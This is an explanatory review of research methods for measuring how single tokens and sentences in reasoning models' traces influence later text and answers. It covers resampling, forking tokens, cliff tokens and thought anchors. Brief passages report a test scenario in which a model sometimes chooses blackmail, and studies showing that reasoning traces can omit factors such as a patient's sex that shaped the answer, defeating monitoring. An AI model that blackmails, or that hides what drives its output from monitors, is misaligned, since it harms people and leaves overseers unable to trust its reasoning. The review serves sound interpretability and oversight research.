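# Measuring how much individual reasoning tokens influence later generation in language models

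## What it means for a reasoning token to influence later text

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. The trace can run to thousands of words of planning, calculation, doubt and checking. Everything in it becomes input for whatever the model writes next, so any word could in principle change the answer. Researchers have developed many ways to estimate which words or sentences do, and they use "influence" for several different quantities.

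### How a model writes

Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". In autoregressive generation, the program repeatedly draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text.

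A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59 and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, while at 10 the four words are almost equally likely. Near zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt always gives the same text. At the temperatures people normally use, the same prompt gives a different trace on each run, so any one trace is a single draw from a large set of possible traces.

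Only the text passes from one round of the loop to the next. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k)), where S(k) is the text after k rounds, M is the model and ⊕ means appending. Real systems also cache intermediate results to save time, but the network could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens. The paper compares the model to a person working on a problem at a whiteboard, who loses all memory every ten seconds and may add one word before each reset. This person would write down whatever they needed for the next ten seconds. They might do several sums in their head before writing one result, and might use a private shorthand.

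On this view, reasoning tokens store the state of a computation, and it is a mistake to read them as an explanation of it. The paper's example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42), where each term depends on all the earlier ones. The program needs the first five numbers to compute 42, but those numbers do not reveal the rule it applied. A second program could add 10 to every number it stores and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back. It would work just as well, but a person who took its stored numbers at face value would be wrong about all of them.

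If this is right, changing the text is a sound way to test for influence, since only the text carries over. But a large effect from changing a sentence would not show that the sentence worked through its English meaning. The argument is conceptual and does not show which tokens matter or how far real models depart from plain English. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that training on so much human writing may lead models to store their state in a form that agrees with the ordinary meaning of the words.

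Inside the network, earlier positions affect later ones through attention. The network holds a vector, or list of numbers, for each token and updates it layer by layer. At each layer, attention adds to a token's vector a weighted mixture of information from the vectors of the tokens before it, with weights computed afresh for each text. In an example from Rose-Hulman lecture slides (2024), attention gives "animal" a high weight when updating the vector for "it", which refers to the animal. Each layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel. A token's vector therefore holds information about earlier text as well as the token's identity, so deleting the word "seven" from a trace is a different experiment from blanking the vectors at its position.

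### Effects on what, and by what route

A token can affect the next few tokens, a later step of the trace, or the final answer. For example, the words "on the one" will almost certainly be followed by "hand", whatever argument comes after. If a cook planning dinner decides to make the sauce first, the order of the later steps changes but the meal stays the same, whereas deciding to cook fish changes the meal itself. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) separately measured how much a sentence shifts the final answer and how much it raises or lowers the chance that a particular later sentence appears.

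A reasoning step can influence later text directly or by changing what the model writes in between. Its direct effect is what it does to later text while everything in between stays fixed, and its total effect also includes what the model would have written differently in between. Suppose a dinner plan opens with "Anna is vegetarian" and later says "buy chickpeas". If the cook crosses out the first line after finishing the plan, the shopping stays the same because chickpeas are still on the list. If the cook crosses it out before writing the rest, dinner may well be roast chicken. The line about Anna has almost no direct effect on the dinner but a large total effect. Similarly, an early plan in a reasoning trace can easily have a small direct effect on the answer and a very large total effect.

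A reasoning step can be necessary for an answer without being sufficient, because the answer may also depend on other steps. It can also be sufficient without being necessary, if another step would lead to the same answer. This second case is common in reasoning traces. For example, a model may compute a value and check it by a second method, and it would reach the same answer if an experimenter deleted either calculation. Deleting one at a time would therefore make both look useless.

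In *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between a token's necessity and its sufficiency. They defined necessity as the drop in the correct answer's log-probability when they blanked the token's internal vectors and left the rest of the trace in place. They defined sufficiency as the gain when they inserted those vectors into a run with no trace. On 100 mathematics solutions, with a small open model (Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct), the two rankings of tokens had a mean rank correlation of −0.07. The top 30% of tokens on each ranking overlapped by 0.28. If that figure is the share of tokens common to both lists, two unrelated rankings would be expected to overlap by 0.30.

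Papers also define the same words differently. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) defines sufficiency for a whole trace, as the probability that inserting the trace would turn a wrong answer into a right one. Its combined measure of necessity and sufficiency replaces a single step and lets the later steps adapt, which makes it closer to a total effect, whereas Zhao and colleagues kept the later text unchanged.

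The last distinction is between one trace and all the traces the model might have written. To study a single trace, an experimenter can delete part of it and check whether the later text is still likely. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) calls the question about a single trace local. This question takes less compute to answer, because the network can compute the probability of every token in a finished text in one pass, without generating anything. Studying all the possible traces requires resampling, in which the experimenter has the model write many rollouts, complete continuations from the same point to a final answer. Re-scoring a finished trace cannot show a total effect, because the text between the deleted part and the text being scored stays fixed.

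Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single trace is not enough to support causal claims about a model, partly because models often bring an idea back after an experimenter removes it. Removing a sentence that carries an essential idea can therefore have little effect on the distribution of answers if the model expresses the same idea later.

### Putting a number on a change in answers

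Resampling yields two sets of answers, one from rollouts that include a step and one from rollouts that do not. The usual way to compare them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same possible answers, it is the sum of P × ln(P/Q) over those answers. It equals zero when the distributions are identical and is positive otherwise.

Suppose that without a certain step the model answers A half the time and B half the time, and that with the step it answers A 90% of the time and B 10%. With the distribution without the step as P, which is the order that Bogdan and colleagues use, the divergence is

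0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511.

With the two distributions swapped, it is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368.

So the order matters, and two papers that both report "the KL divergence" may be reporting different quantities. The divergence also doesn't show which answer a step favored. A step that moved the answers from 50/50 to 10/90 would get the same score of 0.511, although it pushed the model toward B. When there are only two outcomes, researchers can instead report the change in one outcome's probability, whose sign shows the direction.

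KL divergence is also very sensitive to rare answers, so large values should be treated with caution. If the step had moved the model to 99/1 instead of 90/10, the probability of A would have risen by only nine more points, but the divergence would have more than tripled, to 1.61. With 100 rollouts, an estimate of 1% is based on a single rollout. If answer B never appeared, the divergence would be infinite unless the experimenter first adjusted the counts.

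### Text the model would have written, and text it would not

Most of these measurements involve changing the trace, and the result depends on the text the experimenter inserts. Macar and colleagues call new text on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it from what came before, and off-policy if it would not have. Sentences written by hand, by another model, or by the same model in a different context are off-policy. To get on-policy replacements, they had the model write many sentences from the same point and kept those with the meaning they wanted.

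In a scenario that gives a model the opportunity to blackmail someone, inserted sentences that were handwritten (off-policy) had no visible effect on the nearby text 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for resampled (on-policy) ones. The two kinds changed the model's plan at nearly the same rate, 64.7% for handwritten sentences and 67.4% for resampled ones. They differed much more in their effect on the final decision. Handwritten sentences mostly had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail, while resampled ones changed it substantially.

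A null result from an off-policy edit is hard to interpret, because the content may not matter or the inserted sentence may fit so badly that the model ignores or corrects it. Deleting a step doesn't avoid this problem, because the remaining text may also be something the model would never have written. On-policy replacement can only test ideas that the model sometimes produces at that point, and a sentence chosen because it expresses doubt may also introduce other content.

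### Tokens or steps

Most studies of influence score steps, meaning sentences or short blocks of text, rather than individual tokens, in large part because scoring every token takes much more computation. The 20 traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. For a trace of that size, 100 rollouts per sentence comes to about 14,400 rollouts, and 100 per token comes to about 420,000. If the average rollout is half as long as the trace, the model must generate roughly 30 million tokens to score every sentence in one trace and nearly 900 million to score every token. Methods that generate no text need far less computation, but they still commonly require one extra pass through the network for every unit they remove.

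The other reason to study sentences rather than single tokens is coherence. A sentence usually contains one reasoning step, such as recalling a formula or abandoning a plan, and a person can say what it would mean for that step to be absent. That is much harder to do for a token like "the". Bogdan and colleagues preferred sentences to paragraphs because a paragraph is more likely to combine several steps.

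Scoring whole steps instead of individual tokens loses resolution. A score for the sentence "so the total is 19, not 20" cannot show whether the digit or the rest of the sentence influenced the later text, and the outcome may have depended on which token the model sampled at a single position. Researchers also define steps differently. Bogdan and colleagues split traces into sentences, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) splits them at blank lines, and the method of Wei and colleagues lets the user choose. A longer block is more likely to contain something decisive, so typical scores per step are not directly comparable across studies.

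### Why it matters whether the text did any work

People read reasoning traces to learn how a model reached an answer, and AI developers also monitor them for misbehaviour. Both uses assume that the trace influenced the model's output and that a reader can tell which parts did. But a trace can influence the output and still omit something important. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, examined correct medical diagnoses that the model could not have made without a trace. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of them, and the traces almost never mentioned that influence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also found that traces written after a hint can carry part of the hint's effect to the answer without mentioning the hint.

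Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can identify which sentences in a reasoning trace influence later ones. They showed 80 people traces from two models solving school mathematics problems. For each question, participants chose which of four marked earlier sentences, if removed with all the others left in place, would change a given later sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

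That result concerns only direct effects on the wording of one sentence. In the paper's sample question, the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice of earlier sentence is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model started its next sentence differently. A reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence that states the distance, but removing that sentence changed nothing, presumably because the problem itself still gave the figure. People could therefore do badly on questions like this and still be good at spotting the steps that decide an answer.

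Du and colleagues looked at effects on the answer itself, where a sentence's wording can also be a poor guide to its influence. In one trace on a competition geometry problem, a model twice stopped to consider, in similar words, whether it had made a mistake, first in the setup of the problem and then in the coordinates of a point. The probability that the model would reach its eventual correct answer did not change after the first sentence, but it rose from about 52% to about 94% after the second, which led the model to find a sign error.

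## Resampling after a single token

To find out which token in a sentence influenced the answer, an experimenter can stop the model at every position, insert each token it might have written there, and have it continue to an answer many times. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) introduced this method as Forking Paths Analysis in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They used it to look for forking tokens, which lead to very different outcomes when replaced with another likely token. They tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that predates reasoning models and writes short worked answers when prompted to think step by step. Later studies extended the approach to reasoning models.

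### Forking Paths Analysis step by step

The model first writes one answer, called the base path, by always taking the most likely token. At each position in the base path, the program lists up to ten tokens to which the model gave a probability of at least 5%. For each of these tokens, the model writes 30 continuations, starting from the base path before that position followed by the token. A second language model then reads each continuation and extracts its final answer.

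These answers yield two kinds of distribution. One describes what happens after a particular token w at position t:

o(t, w) = Σₛ p(s | x, w) × R(s)

Here x is the base path before position t, s is a continuation, and R(s) is the answer that the continuation reached, written as a list with a 1 for that answer and a 0 for every other. The other distribution describes the position as a whole, and averages over the tokens the model might write there:

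o(t) = Σ_w p(w | x) × o(t, w)

If the continuations are random draws, the likely ones already appear more often, so the unweighted fraction of the 30 that reach each answer estimates o(t, w).

Bigelow and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the current British head of state, which the model begins to answer by stating the year. Suppose it would write "2021" with probability 0.6 and "2024" with probability 0.4, and that 90% of continuations after "2021" name Queen Elizabeth, compared with 5% after "2024". Before the model writes the year, the probability that its answer will name her is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56. After it writes "2021", the probability is 0.90. The increase of 0.34 is the effect of writing "2021" instead of leaving the year open.

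The jump equals (1 − p) × (the answer's share after the chosen token − its average share after the alternatives), where p is the probability of the chosen token. A token that the model would write 99% of the time can therefore change the chance of any answer by at most one percentage point, however much the later reasoning depends on it.

To find sudden shifts automatically, Bigelow and colleagues reduced o(t) to a single number at each position, its Euclidean distance from the distribution at the start of the answer. They then fitted a statistical model made of straight segments to this series and estimated where the breaks between segments fell. They counted an answer as having a change point if the estimated probability of at least one break was 90% or higher. This method can miss a shift between two very different distributions if both are equally far from the first one.

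Change points also depend on the path the model took. If a rare alternative would have led somewhere else entirely, but the base path doesn't contain it, o(t) may barely move. Bigelow and colleagues therefore added a survival analysis. The hazard h(t) is the total probability of those alternatives at position t whose answer distributions lie more than 0.6 from the base token's. With only two possible answers, that means a swing of more than 42 percentage points. The survival rate is the chance of passing every position without drawing such a token:

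S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

This is the standard formula. The paper instead prints one minus the product of the hazards, which would rise as the text gets longer, but the paper's survival curves correctly fall.

### Forks in GPT-3.5's answers

Bigelow and colleagues analyzed about 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Answers with a change point | Mean survival rate |
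|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Track whether a coin is heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Multiple-choice mathematics | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

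In many LastLetter responses, the distribution stayed uncertain until the model wrote the final answer, then concentrated on that answer. Such change points show only that the outcome is settled once the model writes the answer, so the high figure for LastLetter is less striking than it looks.

Other forks came in the middle of the reasoning. One HotpotQA question involved an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most common outcome was the correct answer, Robin Tunney. The model then wrote "Mia", the first name of an actress born on the same day in 1967, and nearly all continuations after that ended with Mia Sara. Replacing "Mia" with "Robin" at that position led to completely different outcomes.

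Some forks had no such obvious explanation. In a GSM8K problem about electricity use, both change points fell on an opening parenthesis, which introduced optional details such as the unit "(kWh)". At the second, the most common answer was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it wrote "by". The correct answer, 21, had been the most common at the start but no longer was by that point.

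Survival rates were low everywhere, even in CoinFlip, where the answer rarely changed. This can happen because small hazards accumulate. For example, thirty positions with a 5% hazard each give a survival rate of 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21. Across all the questions, survival had almost no correlation with the number of change points. The survival calculation also assumes that the text returns to the base path after every harmless substitution, so its result isn't the probability that a new answer would match the old one.

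Analyzing each base path took about a million generated tokens, which cost about $2 with GPT-3.5. The cost grows roughly with the square of the answer's length, since a longer answer has more positions and longer continuations from most of them.

### Separating forks from sampling noise

Thirty continuations give a rough estimate of the chance of an answer. If the true chance is 50%, the standard error is about nine percentage points, so a plot of o(t) will fluctuate even where that chance stays the same. Bigelow and colleagues found nearly the same number of change points with 10 to 20 continuations as with 30, but the smaller samples were subsets of the larger one and shared its errors.

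In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) studied the problem again with far more data. They resampled every token of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 100 exam questions, with 200 continuations per alternative, and did the same at every sentence for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. For two questions they drew 1,000 continuations per alternative. With more samples, most of the jumps disappeared. The curves became flat or drifted slowly, except at a few forks where they still changed sharply, sometimes within a single token. The noise shrank almost exactly as fast as expected if the continuations were independent.

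The forks are therefore real, but the earlier impression that a model's likely answer changes chaotically from token to token came mostly from small samples. The finding also suggests a way to use fewer continuations. If the curve is flat between forks, sampling at neighboring positions measures nearly the same thing, so the answers can be pooled. Pooling made 30 continuations per token about as accurate as 220 without it. For the reasoning model, where the unit was a sentence, the gain at 30 continuations was about threefold.

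Pooling helped least on the 21 questions with the largest forks, where precision matters most, and was marginally worse there than using the raw data. When the program sampled only every 16th token, its probability estimates near forks were off by about 16 percentage points, and it in effect missed the forks. The tests covered two models of 8 billion parameters and continuations of at most 1,536 tokens, so much longer traces may behave differently.

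### Tokens that lead to a wrong answer

Some researchers track only the chance of a correct answer, rather than the chance of every possible answer. In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) took wrong solutions to mathematics problems and sampled 64 continuations after every token. They called a token critical if it was the first after which none of the 64 reached the correct answer, provided that fewer than 5% did so after any later token. In one solution, the critical token was "owed", and replacing it with a word such as "paid" made a correct answer much more likely.

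Of 200 wrong solutions, 199 contained a critical token, but the definition almost guarantees this, because no continuation can succeed once the model has committed to a wrong answer. Replacing the token gives better evidence. When the model was barred from writing the critical token and had to choose another, about 30% of single attempts succeeded, and more than 90% of the problems had at least one success in 64 attempts.

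The critical token differed from the error a human reader marked in 65% of the GSM8K solutions and 87% of those from MATH, a harder set. Of the 100 critical tokens in MATH, 56 came before the marked error and 31 came after it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses less compute to test correct solutions, marking a token as critical if every likely substitute leads to a wrong answer.

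A token that reduces the chance of success to zero may do so only because an earlier token had already lowered it. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, therefore looked for sudden drops. They define a cliff token as one that lowers the share of successful continuations by more than 10 percentage points plus 1.645 standard errors. With 64 continuations sampled before the token and 64 after it, the required drop is between 18 and 24 points. They found 709 cliff tokens in 1,610 solutions by seven models, which took 4,047 hours on A100 GPUs. One cliff token was a second 7 that a Llama model wrote instead of a 3 while factoring 1,092.

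Resampling from just before and just after the first cliff token in each wrong solution tested the token's effect. For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics, a single attempt succeeded 60% of the time when it started before the token and 23% of the time when it started after. Of the solutions that contained at least one cliff token, 32.4% still ended correctly. In one competition problem, the chance of success fell from 69% to 34% at one token and from 44% to 16% at another, then recovered to 80% after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic.

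Many of the 709 are probably false alarms. Ko and colleagues classed 48% of Qwen3-8B's cliff tokens as "deterministic", meaning that the model gave the token a probability above 99%. By the formula given earlier, such a token cannot lower the chance of success by more than one percentage point, yet each showed a measured drop of at least 18 points. Sampling noise probably explains the discrepancy. At a true success rate of 50%, two batches of 64 continuations will differ enough to count as a cliff in about three of every thousand comparisons, and a solution can easily run to hundreds of tokens.

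The test with new continuations avoids this problem because chance differences in the first batch do not carry over to the second. If anything, it understates the effect of real cliffs by averaging them with false ones. Ko and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched off, so the results provide little evidence about long traces.

### The first token of a reasoning trace

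Reasoning models begin their traces in very few ways, which makes the first token easy to study across many problems. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared the 100 shortest and 100 longest traces that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote on a set of mathematics problems. The shortest traces, averaging 262 tokens, tended to begin with "To" or "First", while the longest, averaging more than 24,000, tended to begin with "Okay" or "Alright".

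When Lin and colleagues forced the trace to begin with "To", it became 5.4 times shorter on average for this model and 3.3 times shorter for a larger one. The correlation therefore does not arise only because easy problems produce both a brisk opening and a short trace. However, on difficult tests of mathematics, science and coding, the models kept only 60% and 68% of their original accuracy, respectively, when forced to begin this way.

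Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, investigated how one token can affect so much text. They forced three reasoning models, again distilled from DeepSeek-R1, to begin each trace with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First". On GSM8K, after the first 50 tokens, the smallest model generated about another 1,600 if the trace began with "Okay" or "Alright", and about another 120 if it began with "To" or "First".

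The first token may influence the rest of a trace only by changing the next few sentences, which then set the style for what follows. To test this, Liu and colleagues replaced only the first token of existing traces, kept up to 199 of the following tokens unchanged, and let the model continue. If this explanation were right, the swap should have made no difference.

Replacing only the first token made a large difference to the length of the remaining text. For the smallest model, traces that began with "Okay" or "Alright" normally continued for 1,461 tokens after the first 200. When "To" replaced the first token and the other 199 stayed the same, they continued for only 419. The same swap cut the remainder by about half for the other two models. Replacing an opening typical of short traces with "Okay" had the opposite effect, lengthening the remainder from 48 tokens to 510 for the smallest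 model, but only from 43 to 75 for the 7-billion-parameter one. The effect was weaker in coding, where replacing an opening typical of long traces with one typical of short traces reduced the remaining length by only 5% to 13%.

The first token therefore affects length both directly and through the text in between. The model had written the 199 retained tokens after a different opening, so the mismatch itself might have disturbed it. Any disturbance seems to have been mild. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by about one to three points when the swap shortened the trace, and mostly held steady or rose when the swap lengthened it.

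Liu and colleagues then looked for the positions where the first token still mattered. At every later position, they compared the model's next-token probabilities with "First" and with "Okay" at the start, keeping all other text fixed. They measured the difference using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. Most positions showed little difference. The 10% of positions with the largest divergence accounted for 69% to 82% of the total divergence.

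In one test, the researchers let the model write freely but blocked attention from these sensitive positions to the first token. This removed between 51% and 96% of the difference in length between traces that began with "First" and traces that began with "Okay", although the block applied to fewer than a quarter of all positions. In another test, they kept the first token and changed only the probabilities at the sensitive positions, drawing the next token as if the trace had begun with the other word. Traces beginning with "First" became 3.7 to 7.9 times as long, and those beginning with "Okay" became 53% to 90% shorter.

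Both interventions had more effect than the same treatment at every third position. That comparison favors the method a little, since exchanging two sets of probabilities can only matter where they differ. Still, the results support the view that a single token can keep affecting a trace by influencing a limited number of later choices. They don't show which of those choices matter individually, and all three models learned from the outputs of the same parent model.

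### Estimating a token's value before the model continues

Resampling reveals a token's effect only after the model has written many continuations. Researchers have also asked whether the model's activations already contain some of this information when it processes the token. *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) reports that the more uncertain a reasoning model was at a token, the easier it was to steer by changing its activations. This suggests the activations carry information about paths the model might still take.

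*From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether they also distinguish good next tokens from bad ones. The study selected 500 mathematics problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved in two to six of eight attempts, took one position from a trace on each, and drew 128 continuations for every token with a probability of at least 1% at that position. Nearly all the positions were among the 5% where the model was least sure of its next token. Such uncertainty is easy to measure but is an unreliable sign of a fork, since the model may only be choosing between "company" and "company's", as *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out.

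They defined the value of a candidate token as the chance of a correct answer after it, and its relative value as that chance minus the average over all candidates at the position. The best and worst candidates differed by 7.3 points on average, but most of this gap may be noise. Positions had between five and six candidates on average. If five candidates all had a true success rate of 50%, and each was tested with 128 continuations, the best and worst would differ by about ten points by chance. So the choice of token at a typical point of uncertainty seems to have had little effect on whether the model solved the problem.

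Yang and colleagues trained linear probes, which compute weighted sums of the numbers in the network's internal vectors, to predict relative value. On pairs of candidates whose measured values differed by at least eight points, the best probe ranked the better candidate higher 58.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Ranking the candidates by the probability the model gave them was right 50.9% of the time, so that probability contained almost no information about whether a token would help. Probes trained on shuffled values performed at chance, which indicates that the signal is real. But 58.7% was the best result from hundreds of combinations of layer, vector type and probe size, so it probably overstates the strength of the signal.

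In an online test on 100 problems held out from the probe's training, Yang and colleagues let a probe choose the next token at up to 64 uncertain positions, then sampled 128 continuations from the resulting trace. On average, 54.51% were correct, compared with 50.21% for ordinary sampling, an improvement of 4.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 8.28). Choosing at random among the same candidates gave 51.84%, so the probe's advantage over random choice was only 2.67 points, and with intervals this wide it could easily be smaller. Together, the choices seem to have helped, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

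### Replacing tokens with a stronger model's choices

Another way to find important tokens is to see where a weaker model departs from a stronger one. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) pairs the reasoning model Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training in reasoning.

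At each position, the method computed the cross-entropy between the two models' next-token distributions, which is high when the reasoning model assigns low probability to the base model's likely tokens. If this score exceeded a preset threshold and also stood out from the scores just before it, the reasoning model wrote one token before the base model resumed. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 13.0% to 29.1%. Replacing 25% of tokens at random positions gave 26.4%, and replacing the first 25% of the text gave 25.7%. When the score was used to replace 13% of tokens, accuracy reached 52.4%, above the 43.4% of a reasoning model the same size as the base model.

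The comparison shows that the choice of positions matters, but it makes random replacement look a little worse than it is. The two models would write nearly the same thing at most positions, so many random replacements changed nothing. A random quarter of positions also contains only about a quarter of the strong disagreements.

Shen and colleagues interpret the disagreements as early planning decisions. Strong disagreements did cluster near the start of the text, and words that signal planning made up 33.3% of the classifiable replaced tokens, compared with 1.9% of all classifiable tokens. In one example, the reasoning model inserted a brief "Wait" before an ambiguous clause, and the base model then reread the problem correctly. But two-thirds of the classified replacements were ordinary execution steps, so some of the improvement may have come from the larger model supplying a correct number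 or operation.

This evidence also differs from resampling because the replacement tokens came from a model with over ten times as many parameters, and the base model might rarely or never have chosen them. The gain shows the effect of a few well-placed outside corrections, which may be much larger than the effect of the base model's own alternatives at the same positions.

### What single-token resampling can measure

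When the alternatives come from the model itself, resampling measures a token's total effect on the answer but does not explain it. In the electricity problem, continuations resampled after an opening parenthesis mostly reached one wrong answer, and those after "by" mostly reached another. The parenthesis may have led the model to write down a misleading detail, or it may be more common in a certain style of solution. To separate explanations of this kind for the first token, Liu and colleagues had to hold later text fixed and intervene inside the network.

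Resampling also misses some important tokens because it only compares them with alternatives that the model might write. Suppose a trace reaches "15 × 4 =" and the model writes "60" with near certainty. The rest of the solution may depend entirely on that number, but its score will be close to zero because the model has no likely alternative. To measure its effect, an experimenter would have to insert a wrong number, which is an off-policy edit.

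## Resampling after a whole sentence

A model's next sentence usually varies more across samples than its next token does. For example, a model may propose a certain plan in 60% of samples and do something else in the rest, and an experimenter can compare where the two cases lead. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan et al., June 2025) is based on this comparison. It defines a thought anchor as a sentence with an outsized effect on the rest of the trace.

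### The traces and the sentence types

Bogdan and colleagues used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They had it attempt 1,000 problems from MATH ten times each and chose ten hard ones that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, because they wanted problems the model could get either right or wrong. For each problem they kept one correct and one incorrect trace. At every sentence of these 20 traces they generated 100 rollouts at a temperature of 0.6. They analyzed only the sentences before the point where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer, since later sentences could hardly change the answer.

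They also had another language model, GPT-4o, sort the sentences into eight types by function. Calculation made up 32.7% of sentences, recall of facts and formulas 20.1%, planning 15.5%, and uncertainty 14.0%. Uncertainty includes backtracking, where the model retracts something it wrote earlier. The remaining sentences set up the problem, checked or summarized results, or stated the final answer.

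### From rollouts to a score

To score a sentence S, the experimenter needs two sets of rollouts. In one set, the model continues from the end of S. In the other, it continues from just before S and writes a new sentence, T, in that position. The simplest score compares the answers that the two sets reach:

resampling importance = KL(answers after T ‖ answers after S)

The weakness of this score is that T often means the same as S. If the model rewrites the same plan in slightly different words, the rollout provides no information about what would have happened without the plan. Bogdan and colleagues therefore used an embedding model, a small network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and measured how similar T was to S by the cosine of the angle between their lists. A cosine of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. They kept only the rollouts in which the similarity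 was below 0.8:

counterfactual importance = KL(answers after T, where T differs from S ‖ answers after S)

The filter can change the score a lot. Suppose that 90% of rollouts after S reach answer A and the rest reach B. Of the 100 rollouts that start before S, 60 begin by restating S, and 90% of these also reach A. The other 40 begin differently, and 30% of them reach A. Across all 100, 66% reach A, so resampling importance is 0.21. Counterfactual importance, which uses only the 40 that differ, is 1.03.

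For sentences, filtering removes the factor of 1 − p that limits the measured effect of a likely token. Bogdan and colleagues write that the unfiltered score may overestimate the effect of sentences that the model tends to repeat, but this factor should usually make the score underestimate it.

The filter leaves too few rollouts when the model nearly always writes the same thing. If 95 of 100 replacements restate S, only five rollouts remain, and an estimate that 40% of rollouts reach a given answer has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Sampling error also biases the score upward, because KL divergence cannot be negative. If a sentence has no effect and the answers are split evenly between A and B, the estimated score averages about 0.12 with five rollouts and about 0.01 with 50. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that scores become unreliable with fewer than about ten different replacements.

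Du and colleagues raise the same objection and add that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate the divergence. For example, suppose a sentence leaves the chance of the correct answer at 50% but changes the chances of two wrong answers from 40% and 10% to 10% and 40%. The sentence would score 0.42. The model's behavior really has changed, but the score would mislead anyone looking for the step that solved the problem.

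### Plans, calculations and two different rankings

Before resampling, researchers usually estimated a step's importance by cutting the trace short and making the model answer immediately. Bogdan and colleagues ran this forced-answer test on the same traces. After every sentence, they appended a phrase that introduces the final answer, collected 100 answers, and computed the KL divergence between the answer distributions before and after the sentence.

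The two methods ranked sentence types differently. Calculations had the largest average effect with forced answers, but sentences expressing planning or uncertainty scored consistently higher than calculations and recall of facts on counterfactual importance. Sentences that checked earlier work also scored fairly low on this measure, and statements of the final answer scored lowest.

In one trace, for example, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first arrived at 20 by counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. From sentence 6 to sentence 12, as the model settled on 20, the share of rollouts reaching the correct answer fell steadily. In sentence 13 the model proposed converting the number to decimal first, and the share rose sharply.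 No other sentence in the trace had a higher counterfactual importance.

The paper lists five replacements that the model wrote at that position. One that proposed converting the number to decimal led to the correct answer, but one that proposed converting the first few digits to binary did not. The forced-answer test did not detect the turning point because accuracy was still zero there, since the model had not yet done any of the conversion. The model first wrote "19 bits" in sentence 41, after about 20 sentences of multiplication, addition and powers of two.

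Both rankings can be right because they measure different things. A forced answer depends on how much of the solution the model has already written down, and each calculation adds to that. Resampling lets the model finish, so it measures whether a sentence changes the final answer. Once the model has written that it will convert 66666 to decimal, it will multiply 6 by 65,536 in nearly every rollout. Writing that product brings it closer to an answer it was already likely to reach. A calculation can therefore have low counterfactual importance even if the model needs it, because when the model writes something else at that point, it usually reaches the same answer anyway, perhaps by doing the same calculation a few sentences later.

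Sampling noise is unlikely to explain why planning sentences scored higher than calculations. Calculations were among the sentences the model repeated most often, so their scores came from fewer rollouts, and noise should have inflated those scores more.

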